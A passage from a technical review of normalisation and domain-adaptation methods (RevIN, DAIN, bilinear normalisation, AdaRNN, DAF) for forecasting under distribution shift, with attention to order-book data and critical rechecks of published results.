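Bishi and colleagues checked this property on two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, in an audit of traffic forecasts. When they doubled a real window, Chronos-2's forecasts doubled exactly. When they added 1,000 to the window, the mean absolute error changed by 0.78%, which they attribute to the model's low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM deviated by less than one part in a million. Rounding could matter more for order books, where a price of many thousand ticks may move by a single tick, so subtracting the mean before rounding is safer.

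The result depends on the outcomes shifting with the inputs. Suppose the example series drifts up to 104 for a while but still returns to 100. The model with the fixed mean remains correct, while the rescaled one forecasts a return to the window's average. RevIN therefore assumes that a new level will persist.

### Which parts of RevIN matter

Berthelier and colleagues removed RevIN's parts one at a time. In their tests on new dates and new customers or sensors, the transformer was PatchTST, which reads a series in short segments. They ran most experiments with five random seeds, but the two longest traffic settings with only one. The table gives the mean squared error when the model forecasts 24 steps from the previous 168.

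| Data | No rescaling | Training mean and deviation | RevIN | RevIN without α and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Solar power | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Road traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.30 |

Across all 15 combinations of dataset, window and horizon, RevIN cut the error by an average of 71% relative to no rescaling. The paper reports an average cut of 7% for standardisation by the training data, but the paper's individual results average about 51%. Three of the 15 combinations use synthetic data on which either method removes nearly all the error. Without them, the averages are about 63% for RevIN and 39% for standardisation.

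Even these figures somewhat overstate RevIN's benefit, since the network without rescaling failed to converge on the electricity data. Comparing RevIN with standardisation is more useful, and the results depend on the dataset. RevIN's error was about 95% lower than standardisation's on electricity and 40% lower on solar power, but 12% to 19% higher on traffic. Berthelier and colleagues point out that the traffic data differ little between periods and between sensors, so rescaling has little to correct.

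Removing the learned scale and offset made little difference, changing the error by at most 0.01 on the real datasets. This is unsurprising, because RevIN applies the same two numbers to every window and then undoes them, and the network's own layers can do the same. *APT* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for four other models on four datasets. The scale and offset changed mean squared error by at most 0.004 on average, and increased it on two of the datasets.

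Computing the training loss before converting the forecasts back to their original units did help. On electricity, this cut the error in the table from 0.93 to 0.59. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that this gives small and large customers equal weight. In original units, a window with ten times the standard deviation contributes 100 times as much squared error for the same relative error. Training one forecaster on several stocks with very different volatilities would create the same imbalance.

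The gain also depends on the network. RevIN improved on no rescaling by an average of 32% with DLinear, a simple linear model, which is less than half its average gain with PatchTST. A linear forecast whose weights add up to one, such as repeating the last value, already satisfies f(ax + b) = a · f(x) + b. Such a model adjusts to a new level without rescaling, whereas a large network has to learn to.

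Daily exchange rates fit this pattern. In tests by Li and colleagues, RevIN reduced the error of three larger models but raised that of the very small SparseTSF from 0.352 to 0.478. In Fu and Yang's *Noise or Signal?* (2025), RevIN helped DLinear slightly at 96 days but raised its mean squared error from 0.35 to 0.84 at 720 days.

### Information that rescaling removes

Berthelier and colleagues use a signal with a ceiling to show how the level can matter. Suppose a series cannot exceed 10. After 1, 2, 3 it will probably continue to 4, but after 8, 9, 10 it cannot rise further. Both windows become the same three numbers once rescaled, so a network given only the rescaled values must produce the same standardised forecast for both.

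Rescaling can remove several kinds of useful information from order book data, including the level of depth. A model given depth as an input could learn that the same order flow moves prices further when depth is low, as it was in the Treasury market in March 2020. But if depth is low throughout the window and its fluctuations are proportionally smaller, rescaling makes it look like depth on a calm day.

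Rescaling each column of the order book separately also hides the differences between columns. Suppose the best bid queue stays around 600 lots during the window and the best ask queue around 200. The queue imbalance is then (600 − 200) / 800 = 0.5, a strong signal of buying interest. After rescaling, both queues vary around zero and the imbalance is no longer visible. The spread disappears too, because the bid and ask prices are each centred on their own average.

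Classifiers have a further problem because they lack RevIN's second step, which converts the forecast back to the original scale. A network that outputs "up", "down" or "flat" therefore relies only on the rescaled window. If price swings double around the same level, the rescaled window is unchanged, but fewer outcomes count as flat under a fixed label threshold. The classifier cannot account for this unless it receives the volatility as a separate input.

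Some later transformers feed the lost mean and standard deviation back into their attention layers. Other methods change the rescaling itself.

### Two methods built for order books

Deep adaptive input normalisation (DAIN) predates RevIN by three years. In *Deep Adaptive Input Normalization for Time Series Forecasting*, Passalis, Tefas and colleagues (2019) motivate it with two closely linked companies whose shares cost $1 and $100. Their prices may move in parallel, but a network given the raw prices receives tiny variations around two distant levels.

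DAIN first subtracts W_a · μ_x from the window, where μ_x lists the means of all features and W_a is a learned matrix. It then divides by a learned combination of the features' deviations. Finally, it multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1, which can switch off unhelpful features. If W_a is the identity matrix, the first step is ordinary centring. Otherwise, a shift of b in the inputs leaves a remainder of (I − W_a) · b, so training determines how much of the level reaches the network.

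Passalis and colleagues tested DAIN on FI-2010, the order-book data from five Finnish stocks, always training on earlier days and testing on the next. When predicting price moves ten steps ahead, a simple feed-forward network reached a macro-F1 of 54.7 with standardisation, 59.7 with instance normalisation and 68.3 with DAIN. They also shifted one-minute household electricity data artificially by adding three times the average to every measurement except voltage. The network's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 56.6% with standardised inputs, but only from 78.6% to 78.2% with DAIN. The second test measures robustness more directly, but a constant added to the inputs is the easiest shift for such a method to remove.

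*Data Normalization for Bilinear Structures in High-Frequency Financial Time-series* (2020) first described bilinear normalisation, which rescales the table of order-book snapshots in two directions. It standardises each feature over time, as RevIN does, and separately standardises each snapshot across its features, which preserves differences between the bid and ask queues. The output is a sum of the two results with learned weights. For a window of ten snapshots with 40 values each, the method adds 102 parameters, compared with 4,840 for DAIN.

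The second direction averages prices and quantities together, so how much of the imbalance survives depends on the units of the data. If prices are in the hundreds of thousands and quantities in the hundreds, the prices determine the standard deviation and the differences between queues become tiny.

*Bilinear Input Normalization for Neural Networks in Financial Forecasting* (Tran, Kanniainen and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on raw Amazon and Google order books from ten trading days in autumn 2015. The models were trained on seven days and tested on the next three. The table gives F1 scores for predicting price moves ten events ahead with DeepLOB and with C(TABL), a small attention network.

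| Rescaling | C(TABL) | DeepLOB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| Training mean and deviation | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| DAIN | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| Bilinear | 64.3 | 65.1 |

Without rescaling, both networks score about as well as always predicting the most common class. Most of the improvement over standardisation comes from using the window's own statistics, since DAIN achieves most of it without rescaling along the second direction. With DeepLOB at 20 events, DAIN scored slightly higher than bilinear normalisation.

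The advantage was much smaller when Tran and colleagues had the networks predict the direction and timing of the next price move. Bilinear normalisation then beat standardisation by 1.5 points with C(TABL) and 5.7 with DeepLOB, and DAIN did worse than standardisation with both networks. DAIN is also hard to train. Its three steps need separate learning rates, and the learning-rate multipliers that Passalis and colleagues chose for FI-2010 ranged from a billionth to ten. Tran and colleagues could not get reasonable results from DAIN with C(TABL) on FI-2010.

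These order-book tests show that rescaling each window by its own statistics helps when the data shift from one day to the next. The test days directly follow the training days and do not include a market shock.

### Predicting the level and scale of the future

RevIN uses the mean and standard deviation of the past window to convert its forecast back to the original scale. This assumes that these statistics still apply over the forecast horizon, or that they change by a fixed amount the network can learn. Berthelier and colleagues measured the change in real data and found that it varied over time and between customers.

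*Dish-TS* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses two small networks, both of which take the input window. One estimates the level and scale of the window, and the other predicts those of the forecast horizon. During training, an extra penalty pulls the predicted level towards the horizon's actual average. Fan and colleagues report average improvements of more than 20% over the same models without Dish-TS.

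Dish-TS had a higher mean squared error than RevIN in 21 of the 24 combinations that Li and colleagues tested, which covered four models and six datasets with intervals from ten minutes to a day. This is not surprising for a market price, because predicting the average price over the horizon is nearly the whole forecasting problem, and a poor prediction of that average shifts every forecast in the horizon.

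*Adaptive Normalization for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents slice-level adaptive normalisation (SAN), which divides the window into short slices and rescales each by its own statistics. A separate network, trained first and then frozen, predicts the statistics of future slices. SAN therefore allows for a level that changes within the window or the horizon. In the same comparison by Li and colleagues, SAN beat RevIN in 11 of 24 combinations.

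Li and colleagues' own method, APT, keeps RevIN's scale and offset but generates them from the time of day and the day of the week. Adding it to RevIN lowered the error of all four models on one hourly dataset from electricity transformers, but raised SparseTSF's error from 0.399 to 0.470 on a second. Time of day could well be useful in stock markets, which have a busy opening every morning, but it carries no information about an unscheduled shock.

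Rescaling a window by its own statistics does not correct for a change in persistence. Ye, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Frequency Adaptive Normalization For Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* that a mean and a variance can express basic trends but not seasonal patterns, and they remove the dominant cycles of each window instead. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep instance normalisation as a first step in *Towards Non-Stationary Time Series Forecasting with Temporal Stabilization and Frequency Differencing* and add modules for cycles that change over time.

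### Tick sizes and heavy tails

Prices in an order book move in whole ticks, and the mid-price in half ticks. In a stock whose tick is large relative to its volatility, the mid-price may not change within a window. Its standard deviation is then zero, so programmers add a small constant to keep RevIN from dividing by zero. Berthelier and colleagues met the same problem in electricity data, where missing readings had produced constant stretches. They removed those windows, which a live trading system could not do.

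Rescaling also removes the size of the move from a window with a single price change. Suppose 99 of 100 mid-prices are equal and the last one is different. The rescaled last value is √99, or about 9.9, for a rise of any size, and the negative of that for a fall. The network therefore receives identical inputs for a half-tick fall and a ten-tick fall. When RevIN restores the original scale, it makes the forecast change 20 times larger for the ten-tick fall, which is right only if small and large moves continue or reverse by the same fraction of their size.

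Quantities have the opposite problem, which is occasional extreme values. If a queue holds 200 lots in 99 snapshots and 20,000 in one, the standard deviation is about 1,970 lots. A doubling of the queue from 200 to 400 then changes the rescaled value by only 0.1. Chronos-2 compresses extreme values after standardising, but that does not enlarge the small differences. Taking logarithms of the quantities before rescaling does enlarge them, and the same doubling would then change the rescaled value by about 1.5.

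Fu and Yang tried a more robust version of RevIN, which replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. On Electricity, a benchmark usually sampled hourly, RevIN raised DLinear's mean squared error 96 steps ahead from 13.3 to 104.0, while the robust version gave 12.9. They blame RevIN's failure on extreme outliers, but constant stretches in the data may also have contributed. In their diagnostics, the standard deviation averaged several hundred million times the median distance, which can hardly happen unless the median distance is almost zero. In tests by Li and colleagues, RevIN lowered or matched the error of all four models on electricity use, so the failure may also depend on how Fu and Yang prepared the data.

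The robust version would work poorly on large-tick prices, because the median distance is zero when more than half of the prices in the window are equal. It also ignores a sudden spike, which Fu and Yang note may be the first sign of a new regime. RevIN's standard deviation rises with the spike, so its forecasts allow for larger moves. Fu and Yang also tested a rule that chose between the two approaches for each dataset based on how often its level changed abruptly, but the rule did worse than always using the median.

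The case for removing the price level from order book data is strong, provided all price columns share one mean, which preserves the spread. Choosing the scale is harder. Tran and colleagues describe using statistics from recent history as common practice in finance. A standard deviation from several minutes of trading would rarely be zero in an active stock, but it would respond more slowly to a jump in volatility than one computed from the input window alone.

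## AdaRNN: splitting the past into periods and matching them

AdaRNN (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does all its adaptation during training, whereas RevIN corrects each window as it arrives. AdaRNN splits the training series into periods that differ as much as possible, then trains a single network whose internal states have similar distributions in every period. The reasoning is that a network that copes with very different past periods should also cope with the next one. Researchers now often use AdaRNN as a baseline. Cao and colleagues, for example, ran it under simulated market shocks.

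### Temporal covariate shift

The method assumes that the training series consists of K periods, D_1 to D_K, each with a single distribution. For any two periods i and j,

P_i(x) ≠ P_j(x), but P_i(y|x) = P_j(y|x)

Du and colleagues call this temporal covariate shift. In ordinary covariate shift, the input distribution changes once, between the training and test data. In temporal covariate shift, it also changes within the training data, at unknown dates. The future is treated as another period, with a new input distribution but the same P(y|x).

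Du and colleagues illustrate the assumption with stock prices, arguing that financial factors fluctuate while the economic laws that link them to prices stay the same. This is optimistic for fast market data. Kurth and colleagues found that in futures with small ticks, one relation between order-book imbalance and returns has almost disappeared since 2011. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* calls the setting Du and colleagues assume "temporal shift", and notes that forecasting research has concentrated on it and largely neglected changes in P(y|x).

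If P(y|x) never changes, matching may be unnecessary, because a large enough network trained in the ordinary way on all periods would already learn the right relation wherever data are plentiful. Matching can still help with rare inputs, or if the network would otherwise fit accidental patterns that occur in only one period.

### Finding the most different periods

To choose the periods, Du and colleagues maximise

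(1/K) · Σ_{i≠j} d(D_i, D_j)

over the number of periods K and the positions of the cuts, where d is a distance between two distributions. Limits on the length of a period rule out very short and very long ones.

Du and colleagues split the past into the periods that differ most, even though their aim is to make the periods alike. They base this choice on the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible about what is unknown. Nobody knows how the next period will differ, so they train on the most diverse periods the past can supply. The network would learn little about handling change from periods that resembled each other.

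A later paper by partly the same group supports this with a theorem. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Representation Learning for Time Series Classification*, derive an upper limit on a classifier's error in an unseen domain. It is the sum of four terms:

- the average error on the training periods
- half the largest distance between any two training periods
- half the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest member of a certain set of distributions
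- the error of the best single model for all domains together

The set contains every distribution whose distance from the mixture of training periods is no more than the largest distance between any two of those periods. Cutting the data into very different periods increases that largest distance. This enlarges the set, making it more likely to contain a distribution close to the future one, but the matching stage then has to reduce the distance between periods. Lu and colleagues treat the last term as negligible, although it would grow if P(y|x) changed.

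Du and colleagues search for the cuts greedily. They divide the series into ten equal parts and cut only at the nine boundaries between them. For two periods (K = 2), they measure the distance between the data before and after each possible cut and keep the cut where it is largest. For K = 3, they keep that cut and add the best second one, and so on. They try K = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10.

Suppose the example series has a mean of 100 in the first six parts and 104 in the last four, and that d is the difference between the two averages. A cut after the sixth part gives a distance of 4. A cut one part earlier gives 3.2 and one part later gives 3.4, so the search chooses the correct cut. For K = 5, the greedy search makes 30 comparisons instead of checking all 126 possible splits, but it cannot undo a poor early cut. For K = 10, every part is its own period, so only one split is possible.

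The objective is a poor guide to the number of periods, K. Du and colleagues describe it as an average distance, but it divides the sum over K(K − 1) ordered pairs by only K. If all periods were the same distance d apart, it would equal (K − 1) · d and always favour more periods. Choosing K by the forecast error on held-out data is safer.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The difference between averages would miss the fall in persistence from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the spread of the series but not its mean. The distance in Du and colleagues' main results is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can register such changes. It requires a kernel k(u, v), a function that measures how similar two values are. For a sample of values a from one period and a sample of values b from another,

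MMD² = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 · average of k(a, b)

where the averages run over all pairs of values. If both samples come from the same distribution, two values from different samples are about as similar as two values from the same sample, and the terms roughly cancel.

The result depends on the kernel. With the linear kernel k(u, v) = u · v, MMD² is the squared difference between the two averages. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(u − v)²/2), it also depends on the spread and shape of the distributions. For example, the samples {1, 3} and {2, 2} have the same average, so the linear kernel gives an MMD² of 0, while the Gaussian kernel gives 0.57 + 1 − 2 · 0.61 = 0.35.

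MMD is still a standard tool. *CPDA* (2026), which adapts time-series classifiers to new domains, includes linear and kernel versions of MMD among more than twenty baselines.

### Matching the hidden states

The forecaster in AdaRNN is a recurrent network, which processes a window one step at a time and carries a running summary called the hidden state. At step t, the network combines the new reading with the previous state:

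h^t = δ(x^t, h^(t−1))

The function δ is the same at every step. Du and colleagues mainly use the gated recurrent unit (GRU), in which learned gates control how much of the old state to keep. After the last step, V, further layers turn the hidden state into a forecast. For DeepLOB's input format, V would be 100.

To compare two periods, one feeds the network windows from both and measures the distance between the two sets of hidden states. The simplest version compares only the final states, and Du and colleagues use it as a baseline under the name MMD-RNN. AdaRNN compares the states at every step and gives each step a weight α. The network is trained to minimise

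L = L_pred + λ · 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} Σ_t α_ij^t · d(h_i^t, h_j^t)

L_pred is the forecast error, the sums cover all pairs of periods and all steps, and λ sets the weight of the matching term. The factor 2/(K(K − 1)) turns the sum over pairs into an average.

L_pred first averages the error within each period and then across periods, so a short period counts as much as a long one. If one of two periods holds 10% of the data, each of its windows counts nine times as much as a window from the other. This weighting may itself help a network that has to forecast under unusual conditions, and none of the paper's ablations separates its effect from that of matching.

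Each pair of periods has its own set of weights, which start out equal. After each pass through the training data, AdaRNN checks whether the distance at each step has grown. If it has, the weight is multiplied by

1 + σ(d_now − d_before), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Otherwise the weight stays the same. AdaRNN then divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are four steps, each with a weight of 0.25, and the distance at one of them rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Since σ(0.20) is about 0.55, that step's weight is multiplied by about 1.55 and becomes 0.387. The four weights now add up to 1.137. Dividing each by this total gives about 0.34 for the step with the growing distance and about 0.22 for each of the other three, so the next pass gives more weight to matching that step.

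Because σ(0) = 0.5, any increase in a distance multiplies the weight by at least 1.5 and at most 2. The rule thus depends mostly on how often a distance grows and very little on how much. If one distance rises slightly in five successive passes while the other three shrink, its step ends up with about 72% of the weight.

Du and colleagues train the network on forecast error alone for ten passes through the data before adding the matching, because an untrained network's hidden states carry little meaning.

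Complete matching would be harmful. If the hidden states had the same distribution in every period, the forecasts would too, even if actual outcomes were much higher in one period than in another. The value of λ therefore matters, and in the experiments it ranged from 0.001 for household power to 0.5 for air quality and stocks.

Matching can also remove information about a conditional shift. Suppose the training data include one period with a persistence of 0.9 and one with 0.5. An ordinary recurrent network could learn to estimate the persistence from the shape of the window and adjust its forecast. But a hidden state that encodes the persistence has a different distribution in each period, and the matching term penalises that difference. Without information to distinguish the periods, the best single persistence for one-step-ahead forecasts would be about 0.82, which is too low for the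 first period and too high for the second.

### The experiments

Du and colleagues tested AdaRNN on four datasets.

The air-quality data are hourly readings of six pollutants from four Beijing stations between March 2013 and February 2017. The main comparison tests forecasts one hour ahead, on a test set of 2,832 hours, or about four months. The household power data have one reading per minute, and the network uses five days of data to forecast the next day. It is trained on data from December 2006 to April 2009 and tested on data from February to November 2010.

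The stock data are private and contain 360 financial factors per sample. Training covers 2007 to 2014, validation 2015 and 2016, and testing 2017 to 2019. Judging by the number of samples, the model appears to make one forecast per stock per day. The measure of accuracy is the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between forecast and actual returns, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none.

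The fourth task is to classify six activities, such as walking and lying down, using motion-sensor data from smartphones worn by 30 volunteers. The sensors recorded 50 times per second, so this is the only high-frequency dataset of the four, but the task does not involve forecasting.

The results are averages over five runs. For IC and accuracy, higher is better.

| Data | Measure | GRU | MMD-RNN | Transformer | AdaRNN |
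|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality, Dongsi | RMSE | 0.0510 | 0.0360 | 0.0339 | 0.0295 |
| Air quality, Tiantan | RMSE | 0.0475 | 0.0183 | 0.0233 | 0.0164 |
| Air quality, Nongzhanguan | RMSE | 0.0459 | 0.0267 | 0.0226 | 0.0196 |
| Air quality, Dingling | RMSE | 0.0347 | 0.0288 | 0.0263 | 0.0233 |
| Household power | RMSE | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| Stocks | IC | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.115 |
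| Activities | Accuracy | 85.7% | 86.4% | not reported | 88.4% |

AdaRNN did best on every row. For air quality, the paper reports that AdaRNN reduced error by an average of 73.6% relative to the plain GRU, compared with 61.2% for the transformer and 61.3% for MMD-RNN. These averages do not follow from the paper's own station results. Averaging the reductions in RMSE and MAE over the four stations still puts AdaRNN first, but with a reduction of about 52%, compared with about 42% for the transformer and 39% for MMD-RNN.

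The paper's headline gain of 9% over its strongest rival, the 2020 forecasting method STRIPE, has a similar problem. The 9% is the difference between two of the questionable averages, 73.57 and 64.60. In the station results, AdaRNN's RMSE is about 21% lower than STRIPE's, so here the headline figure understates the gain. STRIPE did have a lower MAE at Dingling, 0.0139 against 0.0150.

The air-quality comparison omits the most important baseline for forecasts one hour ahead, repeating the last reading. It includes the classical linear model ARIMA, whose RMSE is about three times the GRU's at every station. But pollution usually changes little from one hour to the next, and an ARIMA model that receives each new reading can simply repeat it, so the ARIMA forecasts presumably reached much further ahead than the networks' forecasts. If so, they provide little evidence about whether the networks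 beat repeating the last reading.

On household power, the GRU is a weak baseline. AdaRNN's RMSE is 17% below the GRU's but only 2.5% below the transformer's. LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, and Prophet, a forecasting tool that fits trends and seasonal patterns, both had an RMSE of 0.080. The stock gain is also small in absolute terms. The share of the variance in returns that the forecasts explain (the square of the IC) rises from 1.1% with the GRU to 1.3% with AdaRNN.

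The stock test ends in December 2019, so it excludes the market shock of March 2020. None of the forecasting data are sampled more than once per minute.

### Which parts of AdaRNN matter

Du and colleagues tested different numbers of periods on data from two air-quality stations. The error was lowest with three periods at one station and five at the other, and rose when they used more.

They also compared three ways of cutting the data into two periods. The RMSE values suggest that this test used the Tiantan station.

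| Share of data in each period | MMD between periods | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25%, a random split | 0.898 | 0.0233 |
| 25% and 75%, described as the most similar periods | 0.910 | 0.0239 |
| 66% and 33%, AdaRNN's split | 0.932 | 0.0164 |

AdaRNN's split has the largest distance between periods and the lowest error, as the theory predicts. But its distance is only 4% larger than the random split's, while its error is 30% lower. The split described as having the most similar periods has a larger distance than the random split, and its error is slightly higher, though the theory predicts it should be lower. With only three splits at one station, AdaRNN's lower error might be due to chance in where its cut fell. The cuts at 25%, 66% and 75% do not fall on tenths of the data, so this test must have used different cut points from the ten-part search.

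Even the two poor splits give about half the plain GRU's error of 0.0475, and the transformer, which uses no matching, does as well as they do. Much of AdaRNN's advantage over the GRU at this station therefore cannot come from choosing the right periods. MMD-RNN, which received the same periods as AdaRNN but matched only the final states, reached 0.0183, so the step weights account for at most the drop from 0.0183 to 0.0164.

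The weight rule worked better than a small extra network that learned the weights, and both did better after pre-training. Du and colleagues got similar results whether they used MMD, cosine distance, a distance based on covariances, or an adversarial distance, for which a second network tries to tell the periods apart. AdaRNN was more accurate than STRIPE for forecasts of 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours at one station, though both became less accurate as the horizon grew.

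The matching stage does not require a recurrent network. In a pilot study, Du and colleagues applied the weights to a transformer's internal representations, and the error fell from 0.028 to 0.025 at one air-quality station and from 0.035 to 0.030 at another.

### Fixed weights after training

AdaRNN adapts only during training. After that, the step weights are not used and the network's parameters stay fixed, so AdaRNN takes no longer to produce a forecast than any other recurrent network of the same size. It is a form of domain generalisation because it uses no data from the new distribution. Du and colleagues say it differs from earlier domain generalisation methods mainly in having to find the domains itself.

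RevIN's parameters are also fixed, but its forecasts still follow a jump in level. AdaRNN has no mechanism for this. For the air-quality data, Du and colleagues scaled each input to between 0 and 1, so a later reading above the training maximum would enter the network as a number greater than 1.

*Time Series Forecasting with Hypernetworks Generating Parameters in Advance* (2022) criticises AdaRNN and RevIN for learning one general model for all periods, when each period may have its own distribution. Its own method generates new parameters for each coming period from an estimate of how the series are evolving.

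Evidence from stock data suggests that keeping a model's parameters fixed hurts its accuracy. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) found in *QuantBench*, a benchmark for investment models, that distribution shift made models lose accuracy rapidly, and they call for methods that update models continually. Their finding is about stock forecasting models in general, not AdaRNN in particular.

AdaRNN also depends on old data being useful, since the most different periods are often the oldest. In *Incorporating Long-term Data in Training Short-term Traffic Prediction Model*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested whether old data helps forecast hourly taxi and bicycle trips in New York. They trained five networks on the latest 12, 24, 48 or 96 months and tested them on July 2023. For taxis, four of the five networks had their highest MAE with 96 months of data. In the worst case, MAE rose from 7.37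 with 12 months to 7.61 with 96.

These networks did not use matching, so the result does not show that AdaRNN would fail on the same data. Huang and colleagues suspect that both P(x) and P(y|x) had changed. They class AdaRNN as an alignment method and argue that such methods mainly suit changes in P(x). Their method handles the two kinds of change separately and reduced MAE by 2% to 5%.

### Later comparisons

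*Distributional Drift Adaptation with Temporal Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2022) provides the broadest later comparison on forecasting tasks, with twelve methods tested on six datasets. Each method forecast 24 steps from the previous 24. The table compares AdaRNN with the Non-stationary Transformer, which rescales each window and passes the mean and standard deviation it removed to its attention layers.

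| Data | Interval | AdaRNN, MAE | Non-stationary Transformer, MAE | AdaRNN, RMSE | Non-stationary Transformer, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic, San Francisco | 1 hour | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| Electricity use | 1 hour | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.162 | 0.076 |
| Solar power | 10 minutes | 0.106 | 0.077 | 0.123 | 0.147 |
| COVID-19 cases | 1 day | 0.423 | 0.110 | 0.482 | 0.152 |
| Road traffic, California | 5 minutes | 0.093 | 0.079 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
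| Road traffic, Los Angeles | 5 minutes | 0.163 | 0.119 | 0.227 | 0.240 |

AdaRNN has the higher MAE on all six datasets, but the lower RMSE on the three highest-frequency ones. On those three, it apparently makes fewer very large errors but is less accurate on typical readings. That could be an advantage after a shock, although the RMSE differences on the two five-minute datasets are small.

AdaRNN did worst on COVID-19 cases, where only one of the twelve methods had a higher MAE. This series also drifts more than any of the others, by a standard test for non-stationarity. A rising epidemic soon produces case numbers outside the range of every past period, and matching past periods does little to help a model predict them. The dataset also covers only 673 days, so each period would contain few examples.

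For stocks, the most useful check on AdaRNN is the benchmark page of Qlib, Microsoft's open-source platform for quantitative investment. The check is not fully independent, because several of AdaRNN's developers also worked at Microsoft, but it uses a public dataset and 20 random seeds. The dataset, Alpha360, describes each Chinese stock by 360 numbers: the opening, closing, highest, lowest and average prices and the trading volume on each of the past 60 days (*HIST*, 2021).

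On these daily data, AdaRNN's IC was 0.0464 and the plain GRU's was 0.0493. AdaRNN's results varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Given this variation, the gap is too small to conclude that AdaRNN is worse, but the results don't show the improvement that Du and colleagues found on private data. A simulated portfolio based on AdaRNN's forecasts earned slightly more per year, 7.5% against 7.2%, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 percentage points.

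The results for classification are better. Lu and colleagues tested AdaRNN on electrical signals from the arm muscles of 36 people making six gestures. They divided the people into four groups and tested each method on a group left out of its training data. Plain training reached an average accuracy of 67.4%, AdaRNN 75.8% and their own method, DIVERSIFY, 77.1%. AdaRNN used a stronger network than the plainly trained model, so part of its lead may come from the network rather than from matching.

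Researchers have also reused AdaRNN in medicine. *A Deep Learning Framework for Anesthesia Depth Prediction from Drug Infusion History* combines AdaRNN's way of choosing periods with a modified matching stage. But AdaRNN is no longer a standard baseline in time series forecasting. *Learning Latent Spaces for Domain Generalization in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) compares its method with three newer domain generalization methods and leaves AdaRNN out.

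### Periods in an order book

Splitting the data by date suits air quality better than order books. A tenth of the air-quality training data is about four months, so different periods can cover different seasons, but a tenth of a ten-day order-book dataset such as FI-2010 is one trading day. Each day has a busy opening and a quieter middle, so much of the variation lies within periods, where AdaRNN does no matching. Brief disturbances, such as the tariff rumour of 7 April 2025, are far too short to form their own periods.

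The matching stage only needs groups of windows, and the windows in a group do not have to be consecutive, so one could group order-book windows by volatility or depth instead of by date. DIVERSIFY similarly assigns each window to a group by its learned features. If Thawait is right that market stress is a continuum, the boundaries between such groups would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would at least separate calm trading from stress.

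A good forecaster needs information about depth, because price impact depends on it, but depth is also the most obvious difference between calm and stressed windows. Pushing the hidden states of both groups towards the same distribution would therefore tend to remove that information, even if P(y|x) stayed the same.

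## Adversarial training, reweighting and invariant learning

AdaRNN uses a fixed formula, usually maximum mean discrepancy, to measure how much the data distributions of two periods differ. Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second neural network that learns to tell two groups of data apart. Importance weighting changes how much each training window counts. Invariant learning looks for relations between inputs and outcome that held in every past environment, where an environment is a stretch or group of data with its own distribution.

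| Method | Data it needs | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial alignment | Inputs from the new distribution, or several past domains | The relation between the matched features and the outcome |
| Importance weighting | Inputs from the new distribution, and similar inputs in the training data | The relation between the inputs and the outcome |
| Invariant learning | Past environments in which the unreliable relations changed | At least one useful relation |

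### Adversarial alignment

The second network, called the discriminator, receives features from inside the forecaster. It estimates the probability D(h) that a feature vector h comes from the source domain, which supplies most of the training data, and not from the target domain, where the model has to work. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to classify the features correctly, while the forecaster learns to forecast accurately and to produce features that the discriminator cannot classify. Jin, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting via Attention Sharing*, write this as

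min over G_S, G_T, max over D: L(S; G_S) + L(T; G_T) − λ · L_dom

L_dom = −(average of ln D(h) over source features) − (average of ln(1 − D(h)) over target features)

G_S and G_T are the forecasters for the two domains, and they share some layers. L is the forecast error plus the error in reconstructing the input, and L_dom is the discriminator's error. If the discriminator gives source features a 0.9 probability of coming from the source domain and target features a 0.1 probability, L_dom is about 0.21. If it can only guess, both probabilities are 0.5 and L_dom is about 1.39. Training the discriminator lowers L_dom, while training the forecasters raises it, and λ sets how much weight L_dom gets relative to forecast accuracy.

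The best-known method of this kind, the 2016 domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), omits the target's forecast error because it is designed for targets whose outcomes are unknown. The domain adaptation forecaster (DAF) of Jin and colleagues includes that error, so it needs at least a short record of target outcomes.

DAF matches the domains in only part of its network. It forecasts with attention, which looks up similar stretches of the past. The network computes a query from the latest few readings and a key from each earlier stretch, then averages the "values", which encode what followed each stretch, giving more weight to stretches whose keys fit the query. DAF shares queries and keys between the domains and applies the discriminator to them, but each domain keeps its own values. Electricity use and road traffic can then share a rule such as "look at the same hour on previous days"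 despite their different units.

Jin and colleagues tested DAF on hourly electricity use and road traffic, daily sales and daily Wikipedia traffic. To simulate scarce data, they trained on ten days of an hourly target dataset or 20 days of a daily one, plus the full source dataset. Each hourly example covers 168 hours of input and 24 of forecast, so ten days contain only 49 examples per series. The table gives the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute actual values.

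| Target and source | Interval of target | DAF's network, target data only | DATSING | MMD | DANN | DAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, from electricity | 1 hour | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| Electricity, from traffic | 1 hour | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| Wikipedia, from traffic | 1 day | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.042 |
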